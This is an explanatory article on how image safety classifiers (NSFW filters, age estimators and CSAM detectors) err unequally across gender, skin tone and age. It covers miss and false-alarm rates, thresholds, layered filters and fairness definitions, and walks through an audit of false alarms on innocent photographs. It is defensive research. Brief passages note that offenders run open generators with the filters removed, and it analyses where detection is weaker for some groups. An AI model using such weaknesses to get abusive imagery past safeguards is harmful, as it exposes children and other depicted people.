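# Unequal protection from safety classifiers across demographic groups

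## What the classifiers do and the two ways they fail people

Safety classifiers for images are machine-learning models that take a picture and return a label or a score, such as how likely it is to be sexually explicit. Online platforms run them on what users upload. Companies that offer image generators run them on users' written instructions, the photographs users supply and the finished pictures. Much of this screening is for sexual imagery, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is real or generated images or videos that sexually depict children.

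These models learn from image collections in which some groups of people appear far more often than others. Researchers have asked whether this leads the models to make more mistakes about people of certain skin tones, genders or ages. A classifier can block a harmless picture of someone or let an abusive one through. A group can suffer more of one error without suffering more of the other, so the answer depends on which error is being measured.

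### Three kinds of classifier

An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores how likely an image is to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. Early versions computed the share of skin-coloured pixels in an image and treated a high share as a sign of nudity. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) lists the weaknesses of that method, including its sensitivity to lighting and to differences in skin colour.

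Most current models learn from labelled examples instead, and their outputs vary. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined one model that gives each image five scores, for categories such as "neutral", "sexy" and "porn", and another that gives a single score between 0 and 1. They also examined the filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. This filter converts a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and does the same for a set of sensitive words, such as "nude", "sex" and "porn" (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *UnsafeBench*). If the picture's numbers are close enough to those of a word, the filter flags the picture and the user gets a black square. The classifier used in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) grades images as neutral, low, medium or high.

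An age estimator predicts how old a person is, or whether the person is a minor, usually from the face. An abuse classifier looks for CSAM that nobody has catalogued. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection software, offers one to platforms and reports that it classed more than 3.8 million files as suspected new CSAM in 2025 (Thorn, 2026). That total includes an unknown number of false alarms. Google's equivalent gives each file a priority for human review, and a higher priority means the file is more likely to be CSAM.

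The three kinds overlap in practice because explicitness alone does not determine whether an image is abusive. An NSFW classifier may give the same score to explicit pictures of a seventeen-year-old and a twenty-year-old. Distinguishing them requires estimating age, which a separate age estimator or the abuse classifier itself can do.

### One request through an image generator

A user might upload a photograph of a classmate and ask an image generator to undress her. Classifiers can intervene at four points. The first comes long before the request, when developers use training-data filters to remove images the generator would otherwise learn from. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that a model never trained on abuse material should be less able to produce it.

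The remaining checks happen while the user waits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes them for a current product. Language models first check the written request against the company's policies and refuse it if it violates them. If it passes, a second model examines the text together with any uploaded image. The classmate's photograph is harmless on its own, so this check has to consider both what the picture shows, including how old she looks, and what the user wants done to it. Finally, an output filter examines the finished image before the user sees it. Video generators follow the same pattern, but OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* also lists video frames and transcripts of the sound among the material checked.

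For sexual content, nearly all of the protection comes from these filters rather than from the generator's own tendency to avoid forbidden images. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke such images and ran them through the whole system. Across all categories of harm, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, but only 10.4% of the sexual prompts did. The safeguards blocked another 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and 0.52% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, the 0.52% figure does not describe ordinary use.

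None of this applies to a generator that someone runs on a home computer with the filters removed. Offenders prefer open models for this reason, according to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery and works to get it taken down. Some offender forums ban members who use cloud services to make such imagery. The later classifiers can catch images made on a home computer only if someone uploads them to a platform that scans for them.

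### Why matching known files is not enough

Platforms also use hash matching, a much older tool against CSAM that involves no judgement about the person in the picture. It converts a file into a short numerical signature, or hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, describes this as asking whether a number is in a database. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters the file, but perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, tolerate cropping, resizing and small edits, so they also find near-copies.

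Both kinds need an original on the list, and a newly generated image has none. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that once analysts find and assess a realistic generated image, its signature goes on the list and platforms can stop later copies. This doesn't stop the image from appearing the first time, and new images are becoming more common. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

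A platform that wants to stop new material therefore needs a classifier, and companies commonly use both tools. OpenAI checks uploads against lists of known files and runs Thorn's classifier to look for new material. Smaller developers may have less protection than they think. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that its general moderation tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. The tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

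The change from hash matching to classifying matters for equal protection because a classifier infers age and explicitness from appearance, which differs between demographic groups. Hash matching doesn't depend on what the child looks like.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Most classifiers return a score rather than a plain yes or no. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and the system flags every image that scores above it. Leu and colleagues, for example, used 0.7 for two of their models. Once the threshold is set, two quantities describe how the classifier performs.

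- The false-alarm rate is the number of harmless images that the classifier flags, divided by the number of all harmless images. Statisticians call it the false positive rate.
- The miss rate is the number of harmful images that the classifier lets through, divided by the number of all harmful images. This is the false negative rate.

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless images and 100 harmful ones, first with a threshold of 0.7 and then with 0.5. The counts here are invented.

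| Threshold | Harmless images flagged | Harmful images let through | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 of 1,000 | 15 of 100 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 | 6% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold cuts misses and raises false alarms without changing the model. Catching more abuse this way is not always worth the extra false alarms, because harmful images are usually rare. If a million uploads contain 100 harmful images, a classifier that catches 85 of them with even a 2% false-alarm rate also wrongly flags about 20,000 harmless ones. The platform must then have someone review the flagged images or block them unseen.

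Real classifiers also balance the two errors differently. Qu and colleagues tested Q16, a small specialised classifier, and GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model that can read images, on a set of images that included hateful ones. Q16 had a false-alarm rate of 16.6% and a miss rate of 30.6%, while GPT-4V had a false-alarm rate of 42.5% and a miss rate of 14.4%. Q16 had the higher F1-score (0.533 to 0.423), a common measure that combines both kinds of error into one number, even though it missed more than twice as large a share of the hateful images. A classifier can therefore score higher on a single measure of accuracy while protecting people less.

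Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only harmless images, which are easy to get, but measuring the miss rate requires harmful ones. Leu and colleagues measured only false alarms, citing the lack of reliable collections of explicit images and the ethical problems of downloading and keeping such material. For CSAM the obstacle is also legal, since possession is a crime. As a result, much of the research on group differences concerns false alarms, and those results are not evidence about misses.

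### Who bears each error

A false alarm removes a harmless picture and the person shown in it. Leu and colleagues found that all three of their classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men. In the two photograph collections they used, men already outnumber women by 1.6 to 1 and 2.2 to 1. A filter that discards more pictures of women would widen that imbalance, and models trained on the remaining pictures would inherit it. An output filter with the same tendency would return fewer pictures of women to people who ask for them. On social media, users would see fewer women, and artists who depict the female body would lose visibility and income. Leu and colleagues inferred these effects from the error rates and did not measure any on a working platform, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

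False alarms from an abuse classifier can also hurt the person who uploaded the picture. OpenAI bans accounts that try to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Human experts review the material a classifier flags, which should catch many mistakes, but a parent who uploads a bath-time photograph could still be banned and reported if the reviewers miss one.

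When a classifier misses an abusive image, the person depicted remains exposed. The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which nearly 70% of survivors of abuse imagery reported constant fear of being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% had already been recognised. That survey predates modern image generators and concerns photographs of real abuse. The IWF argues that generated images do the same damage. It has documented freely downloadable models that offenders trained on pictures of one known victim, now in her twenties, whom it calls Olivia.

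Some generated images have no identifiable victim of this sort. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes how synthetic images can still harm real children through abuse images in the training data, the editing of real photographs, and resemblance to an identifiable child. When a figure resembles nobody, the harm is more diffuse, and the IWF's case against such images is that they normalise abuse and may encourage offending. In 2025 girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images for which the IWF recorded the child's sex, so a classifier that missed images of girls and boys at the same rate would still miss mostly images of girls.

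The two errors also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. A user whose picture disappears can complain, which alerts the platform to the error, but the classmate in the example above may never learn that the image exists.

### The age of a user and the age of a person in a picture

Age estimators have two uses that are easy to confuse. Websites and shops use them to check whether a customer is old enough to enter or buy something, while safety systems use them to judge whether a person in a picture is a child. Most published testing covers the first use.

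NIST, the American standards institute, runs the largest programme. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, distinguish age estimation, which gives a number, from age verification, which determines only whether someone is above a limit. Estimates can be wrong by several years, so operators often add a margin. Under the Challenge-25 rule, anyone who appears younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way, even where the legal limit is 18.

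Suppose an age estimator takes a sixteen-year-old girl for twenty-six. If she is a customer, she gets into a site meant for adults, and the harm comes from what she finds there. If she is in an explicit picture, the system treats it as adult pornography, and she is exposed to everyone who sees it. If the estimator instead takes a twenty-six-year-old woman for sixteen, a customer has to find her passport. With an explicit picture, the system can block a lawful image and bring suspicion on whoever uploaded it.

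The margin is also much harder to use with pictures. A customer who fails the check can prove their age with a document, but a person in a picture can't, and a generated person has no documents. A filter that treated everyone who looks under 25 as a child would catch more abuse but also block a great many lawful images of young adults.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion because its meaning depends on the task. Hanaoka and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a minor whom the estimator passes as old enough. When the task is to find children in abusive pictures, the same overestimate of age contributes to a false negative.

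### How studies sort people into groups

Comparing error rates between groups requires somebody to decide who belongs to which group. In most studies of image classifiers, annotators record how the person in a picture appears to them, so the labels describe perceived rather than self-reported gender, skin tone and age. Leu and colleagues used perceived labels for two genders and two skin tones, lighter and darker. Other studies use a finer skin-tone scale, such as the six-type Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology or the ten-shade Monk scale. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), for instance, raters assigned Fitzpatrick types and age ranges to people in generated images, who can only be labelled by appearance because they cannot report anything about themselves.

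Official records are an alternative for real people. Hanaoka and colleagues had records of age and, for some of their photographs, of sex and country of birth. Country of birth is only a rough guide to skin tone, and annotators sometimes disagree about skin tone.

Perceived attributes suit the question in one respect, because a classifier also works only from appearance. They suit it less well when the categories are coarse. A test that reports results for women and for darker-skinned people separately may not reveal a problem confined to darker-skinned women. Groups like this, which combine two or more attributes, are called intersectional. Age bands can cause a similar problem, as in Leu and colleagues' use of one band for children up to 14 and another for people from 15 to 29, which puts the legal boundary at 18 inside a single band.

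## How unequal error rates become unequal protection

A miss rate describes a classifier. The harm a group suffers also depends on how often people try to make abusive images of its members and how often the generator produces what they ask for. For each group:

expected harmful images released = attempts × chance that the generator complies × miss rate

Suppose users make 1,000 attempts to generate harmful images of group A and 4,000 of group B. The generator complies with half of them, and the output filter misses 10% of the harmful images of either group. Then 50 images of group A and 200 of group B get through, so group B suffers four times the harm despite the equal miss rate. The filter's miss rate for group B would have to fall to 2.5% to equalize the harm. Attempts are probably far from even in practice, judging by the IWF's figures for girls.

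How often a model complies with harmful requests can also differ between the groups targeted. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited language models with prompts aimed at racial, religious, gender and disability groups, and found "protection gaps" that do not show up in overall toxicity scores. The audit tested models that generate text, not safety classifiers, so it shows only that compliance can vary with the target. Compliance also determines how much harm a filter's misses cause. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. With the same block rates, the guardrails reduced attack success by 45 percentage points for one model and by one point for another.

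### One threshold, two miss rates

In this invented example, a classifier gives harmful images of group A an average score of 2.0 and harmful images of group B an average of 1.5. Harmless images of both groups average 0. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the system flags every image that scores above 1.

Group A's harmful images score one standard deviation above the threshold on average, so 15.9% fall below it and get through. Group B's average only half a standard deviation above it, so 30.9% get through. The two groups' harmless images score alike, so the false-alarm rate is 15.9% for both, and testing the classifier only on harmless images would show no gap.

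Lowering group B's threshold to 0.5 cuts its miss rate to 15.9%, the same as group A's, but raises its false-alarm rate to 30.9%. The classifier gets no better at telling group B's harmful images from its harmless ones. D-prime, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, measures that ability, and it stays at 2.0 for group A and 1.5 for group B at any threshold.

The gap does change with the threshold. At a threshold of 2 for everyone, the miss rates are 50.0% and 69.1%, while both false-alarm rates fall to 2.3%. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which raising the threshold took the false-alarm gap close to zero and the miss-rate gap close to one, its maximum. The same model then looked fair when judged by false alarms and unfair when judged by misses.

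A test should therefore use the operator's threshold. ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard for measuring group differences in biometric systems, recommends a single threshold for all groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this recommendation and warns that choosing the best threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is.

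### What false alarms reveal about misses

Harmless images are much easier to collect than harmful ones, so false alarms are easier to measure than misses. How well false alarms predict misses depends on why scores differ between groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes several patterns in classifiers that score online comments for toxicity. In a score shift, the classifier gives one group consistently higher or lower scores for both harmful and harmless material. In low separability, the scores for a group's harmful and harmless material overlap more than they do for other people.

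The table adds two groups to the example above, with the threshold still at 1. All of group C's scores are half a point higher than group A's. Group D's harmless images score higher than group A's, and its harmful images score lower.

| Group | Harmless average | Harmful average | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
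| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Groups C and D have the same false-alarm rate, about twice group A's, but group C is better protected than group A and group D is worse protected. Testing on harmless images can't reveal this difference because it measures only false alarms.

Face recognition shows such a shift in practice. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) ran four face matchers, programs that score how alike two faces are, on 53,231 police photographs. All four gave higher scores to pairs of African-American faces than to pairs of white faces, whether or not the two pictures showed the same person. At a fixed threshold, African Americans therefore had more false matches and generally fewer missed matches. For one matcher they also computed d-prime, which was almost equal for the two groups, at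 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes this pattern of errors as the general consensus of earlier studies. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019) found that four algorithms all needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for white faces to keep false matches equal.

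Research on hate-speech detection shows that a gap in false alarms between groups can be uninformative about misses. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as classifiers and compared groups within the same sentence templates. The gaps in miss rate remained under this control, while the gaps in false alarms shrank towards zero. Before this control, one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for other groups. But 8 of its 13 false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups. A collection of harmless photographs could mislead in the same way if it had more beach scenes among its pictures of women than among those of men.

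A higher false-alarm rate for a group therefore suggests a lower miss rate only if there is evidence that all of the group's scores have shifted in the same direction, and getting that evidence requires at least some harmful images. With age estimators, a low false-alarm rate can be a warning sign, because an estimator that adds three years to everyone in a group will mistake fewer of the group's adults for minors and more of its minors for adults.

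### Chains and layers

Suppose a system blocks an image as CSAM only if one classifier labels it explicit and another labels it as showing a minor. On abusive images of group A, the first is right 95% of the time and the second 92%. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% and miss 12.6%. For group B the rates are 90% and 80%, so the system catches 72% and misses 28%. The gaps of 5 and 12 points in the individual classifiers produce a gap of 15.4 points in the whole system.

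Multiplying the rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the age judgement is equally reliable on images the first classifier catches and on images it misses. If both classifiers fail on the same images, such as dark or blurred ones, the system misses fewer images than multiplication predicts. With complete overlap, the miss rate is that of the weaker classifier, 8% for group A and 20% for group B. If the errors never coincide, the two classifiers' miss rates add up to 13% for group A and 30% for group B. The gap between the groups could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 22 percentage points with the same four detection rates, depending on how the errors overlap in each group.

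*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies decisions of this form, such as hiring, where a candidate has to get an interview and then an offer. It proves that the ratios between groups multiply from stage to stage. In the example above, the ratios of 1.06 and 1.15 make the system 1.21 times as likely to catch an abusive image of group A as one of group B. The proof requires both rates to be measured on cases that ought to pass the whole chain, and the second rate to be measured only on those that passed the first stage. A developer who tests the explicitness classifier on adult pornography and the age estimator on ordinary portraits meets neither condition.

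*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives a stronger result for a different definition of fairness, under which similar individuals should be treated similarly. A pipeline with only two stages can be arbitrarily unfair, and naive auditing doesn't uncover the unfairness.

Most generators also have several layers, any of which can block a request on its own. An image gets out only if every layer misses it, so the miss rates multiply if the layers' errors are independent. In the threshold example, the miss rates were 15.9% for group A and 30.9% for group B. Adding a check on the written request that misses 20% of attempts against either group lowers the combined rates to 3.2% and 6.2%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3, but an attempt against group B is still about twice as likely to succeed.

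Adding a second filter with the same weakness as the first can widen the ratio between the groups' miss rates. If each filter misses 15.9% for one group and 30.9% for the other, and their errors are independent, together they miss 2.5% and 9.5%, a ratio of nearly four. If the second filter fails on exactly the same images as the first, it catches nothing more. Overlapping errors therefore increase misses here, whereas they reduced them in the chain.

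The assumption that layers err independently is doubtful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) used kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare text filters for training data with three guardrails. One blocklist of sexual words had a kappa of 0.25 to 0.50 with the guardrails, and the other filters agreed with them only weakly. Two accurate filters would also agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors.

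Account bans reduce the number of attempts but can widen the ratio between the groups. Suppose a company bans a user at the first blocked attempt, and the user keeps trying until then. With the filter from the threshold example and a generator that always complies, the expected number of images released is the miss rate divided by one minus the miss rate, which is 0.19 for group A and 0.45 for group B. Both numbers are small, but the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.4. Human review of flagged images does not change the miss rates, because reviewers never see the images the classifier misses.

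### Three definitions of equal treatment

Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness. Three of them matter most for safety classifiers.

- **Equal miss rates.** Abusive images have the same chance of getting through whichever group they depict. This is a case of what Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equal opportunity, if having the image caught counts as the favourable outcome.
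- **Equalised odds.** Both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same for every group.
- **Equal calibration.** A score means the same thing for every group. If 70% of group A's images with a score of 0.7 are abusive, so are 70% of group B's.

The last two conflicted in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied, also correctly, that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

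Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a scoring system can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which is the share of cases that are truly positive. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group and that average scores are equal across groups, both for truly positive cases and for truly negative cases. Meeting all three approximately requires being close to perfect prediction or equal base rates.

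Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that shows the conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Here p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose that 2% of the images of girls on a platform and 1% of the images of boys are abusive. The classifier misses 10% of the abusive images in each group, and half of the images it flags in each group are abusive. The equation then gives false-alarm rates of 1.8% for girls and 0.9% for boys. If the false-alarm rates were made equal while the miss rates stayed at 10%, a flag would be more likely to be correct for girls than for boys, which matters to reviewers who decide what to look at first.

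In this example the miss rates could stay equal while the false-alarm rates differed. Calibrating the whole range of scores is a stricter requirement. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate, such as the miss rate. But if the developer can't improve the classifier for the worse-served group, the only way to equalise that rate and keep the scores calibrated is to withhold information about a random share of the other group and give those cases their group's average score. For abuse detection, that would mean deliberately letting through more images of group A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of "levelling down", which makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

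The conflict between calibration and equal error rates is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can give equal error rates at one cutoff if, in each group, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive is above the cutoff and the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative is above one minus the cutoff. According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), ordinary training for low error often produces calibration within groups by itself, so developers usually start with unequal error rates when base rates differ.

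Philosophers disagree about which definition captures fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes one camp, including Hedden, that requires scores to have the same evidential meaning for everyone. Others ask whether the people who use an algorithm show equal care for each group. Lazar and Stone, for example, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and its makers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. The entry also distinguishes predictions of future events from judgements about present facts. Whether a photograph is an abusive picture of a child is already a fact, so a better classifier can approach perfect accuracy, where the fairness definitions no longer conflict. Predictions of reoffending differ because there is no such fact to detect when the decision is made.

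Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to all definitions of fairness that compare error rates, because those rates depend on how hard a group's cases are as well as on how the system treats them. In Florida data on violent reoffending, they found a much higher false-alarm rate for black defendants, even though the predictions separated those who reoffended from those who didn't slightly better among black defendants than among white defendants. Similarly, if offenders made more borderline images of group B, a classifier that applied the same standard to every group would have a higher miss rate for group B. This is a good reason to compare images of similar difficulty before blaming the classifier. But the people depicted in missed images are exposed whatever the cause, so the miss rate remains the direct measure of protection.

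### Should each group have its own threshold?

Hardt and colleagues showed that setting a separate threshold for each group can generally equalise miss rates without retraining. Equalised odds is harder to reach because miss rates and false positive rates must both match across groups. This may require choosing at random between two thresholds for some groups, and the worst-served group then limits performance for everyone.

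The drawbacks of separate thresholds again depend on whether a group's scores are shifted or poorly separated. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common threshold of 0.50 gives group A a false-alarm rate of 26.7% and a miss rate of 28.2%, while group B's rates are 9.3% and 52.6%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 changes its rates to 26.9% and 26.6%, which nearly closes both gaps. By Chouldechova's equation, however, the share of group B's flags that are correct falls from 68.5% to about 54%. The book suggests that equal miss rates may be what matters for a screening test that triggers a second look, and an abuse classifier with human review is such a test.

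Supporters of separate thresholds also argue that the alternatives use group membership covertly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined models that use group labels in training but not in decisions. In a hiring simulation, such a model used hair length as a stand-in for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. Separate thresholds, by contrast, preserve the ranking within each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the best theoretical trade-offs between fairness and performance use group-specific thresholds.

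The main argument against setting different thresholds for different groups is that two people with the same score would get different decisions, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes as a violation of individual fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single risk threshold for everyone, based on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If correct decisions carry no extra benefit and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every image with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, regardless of who it shows.

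That argument concerns probabilities, however, and the same raw score may correspond to a different probability of harm in each group. In the threshold example, suppose harmful images are equally common in groups A and B. At a score of 1, the odds that an image is harmful are then about 1.5 times as high for group B as for group A. Applying the same probability cutoff to both groups requires a threshold of 0.75 for group B.

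| Rule for group B | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same raw score as group A | 1.0 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| Same probability of harm as group A | 0.75 | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Same miss rate as group A | 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |

So applying the same standard of risk to both groups supports a lower raw threshold for group B in this example. Lowering it as far as 0.5 needs a further reason, such as a miss doing more harm to people in group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harm from errors could justify separate thresholds.

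For images, the practical objection is probably stronger than the philosophical one. The system would have to infer each person's skin tone, gender or age group from the picture before choosing a threshold, and mistakes would put people under the wrong threshold. The law may also prevent this. Lipton and colleagues note that the legality of openly using different rules for different groups is debated in American discrimination law.

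An operator can avoid sorting people by group by lowering the threshold for everyone. At 0.5, the miss rates in the example are 6.7% for group A and 15.9% for group B. Group B gets the same protection as it would with its own threshold, and group A gets more. But the false-alarm rate rises to 30.9% for both groups, which is too high for many platforms. Better training data for group B would avoid the extra false alarms if it raised the average score of the group's harmful images to 2.0, since group B's miss and false-alarm rates would then match group A's at the original threshold.

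## Tests on innocent photographs

The main evidence on false alarms comes from an audit by Leu and colleagues. They ran three NSFW classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people and counted how many each one flagged. They treated every photograph as safe for work, so they counted every flag as a false alarm and could not measure how often the classifiers missed unsafe images.

### The classifiers and the photographs

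NSFW-CNN, one of the three classifiers, is a convolutional neural network, a common type of image model that combines small visual patterns into larger ones. Its developers trained it on an unspecified number of images scraped from the web. It flags a picture if the score for "porn" exceeds 0.7.

The other two build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture's embedding should be close to the embedding of a caption that fits it. One of the two, which Leu and colleagues call the CLIP-classifier, feeds the picture's embedding into a small extra network that outputs a single NSFW score. This network was trained on about 242,000 images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web pictures. LAION, the organisation behind the collection, released the classifier for people who wanted to filter the collection. The threshold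 is again 0.7.

CLIP-distance is the filter from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compares pictures with sensitive words for 17 NSFW concepts, and its developers did not publish the list. It needs no training of its own.

The photographs came from two collections in which annotators had already labelled the people. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains about three million captioned pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO contains about 200,000 pictures with labels for the objects in them. Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived attribute, so the gender comparison excluded photographs showing both men and women. That left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men from GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO. As a control, they added 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection without any people.

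| Classifier | PASS (no people) | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 10 flagged (0.09%) | 49 flagged (0.42%) | 68 flagged (0.61%) |
| CLIP-classifier | 1 flagged (0.01%) | 249 flagged (2.14%) | 834 flagged (7.51%) |
| CLIP-distance | 131 flagged (1.12%) | 144 flagged (1.24%) | 520 flagged (4.68%) |

The CLIP-classifier almost never flagged a picture without people, but it flagged one in thirteen of the GCC photographs. NSFW-CNN also flagged pictures of people more often than scenery. Leu and colleagues report similar rates for it on PASS and MSCOCO, about 0.4% each, but 10 pictures out of 11,685 is 0.09%.

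### Women and men

The gap between women and men appeared in both collections, but its size varied enormously.

| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

On GCC, the CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5% of pictures of women and 0.66% of pictures of men, a ratio of 28 to 1. These rates imply about 795 flagged pictures, slightly fewer than the 834 in the overall count. The difference hardly matters, because even if all the missing pictures showed men, the men's rate would be only 1.2%. At the other extreme, CLIP-distance flagged pictures of women and men in MSCOCO at almost the same rate. Its gap on GCC is small but larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

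Part of the gap may come from the photographs rather than the classifiers. The audit compared all pictures of women with all pictures of men without matching them for clothing or pose. If web photographs show women in swimwear or suggestive poses more often than men, a classifier that judged everyone by the same standard would still flag more women. Leu and colleagues acknowledge that GCC's lenient collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble NSFW material. The CLIP-classifier's gap was 17.9 percentage points on GCC and 4.3 on MSCOCO. However, when the researchers looked at the flagged pictures, most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of those had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity. The researchers did not count the pictures in each category, so it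 is unknown how much clothing and pose contributed to the gap.

Testing classifiers on nude paintings roughly holds nudity constant. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* tested three other classifiers on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and counted every flag as an error. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector, a model from the dating app Bumble, flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. Of the 81 works that all three flagged, 92.6% showed at least one female body, but female nudes also outnumber male ones four to one in the collection. Two of the classifiers therefore still flagged women more often when everyone was undressed, but the gap was much smaller than the CLIP-classifier's. These results can't show how much of the CLIP-classifier's gap is due to clothing, because the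 photograph audit used different classifiers and images.

### Lighter and darker skin

In both collections, every classifier raised more false alarms for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people. The percentages for darker skin are based on few flagged pictures, and the counts are in brackets.

| Classifier | GCC, lighter | GCC, darker | MSCOCO, lighter | MSCOCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
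| NSFW-CNN | 0.73% | 0.095% (1) | 0.49% | 0.22% (3) |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.35% | 1.91% (20) | 2.35% | 1.18% (16) |
| CLIP-distance | 5.19% | 1.62% (17) | 1.59% | 0.74% (10) |

The lowest rate comes from a single flagged picture out of 1,048. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.002% to 0.53%, so the nearly eightfold difference between lighter and darker skin for NSFW-CNN on GCC could easily be much smaller or larger. On MSCOCO, NSFW-CNN flagged three pictures of darker-skinned people, too few to establish any difference. The gaps for the two CLIP-based classifiers are too large to be explained by chance. Leu and colleagues urge caution about the skin-tone results because their collections had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people.

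The lower rate of false alarms for darker-skinned people may come with more missed explicit images, if the classifiers give lower scores to all pictures of them. In the study of artistic nudes, Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks but also recognised only 72% of a set of pornographic images, compared with about 95% for the other two classifiers. A single classifier could likewise flag fewer pictures of darker-skinned people, explicit or not, perhaps because the explicit images in its training data mostly showed lighter-skinned people. But the darker-skinned people in these collections may instead have worn more clothing or posed differently, in which case the lower rate would have no bearing on misses.

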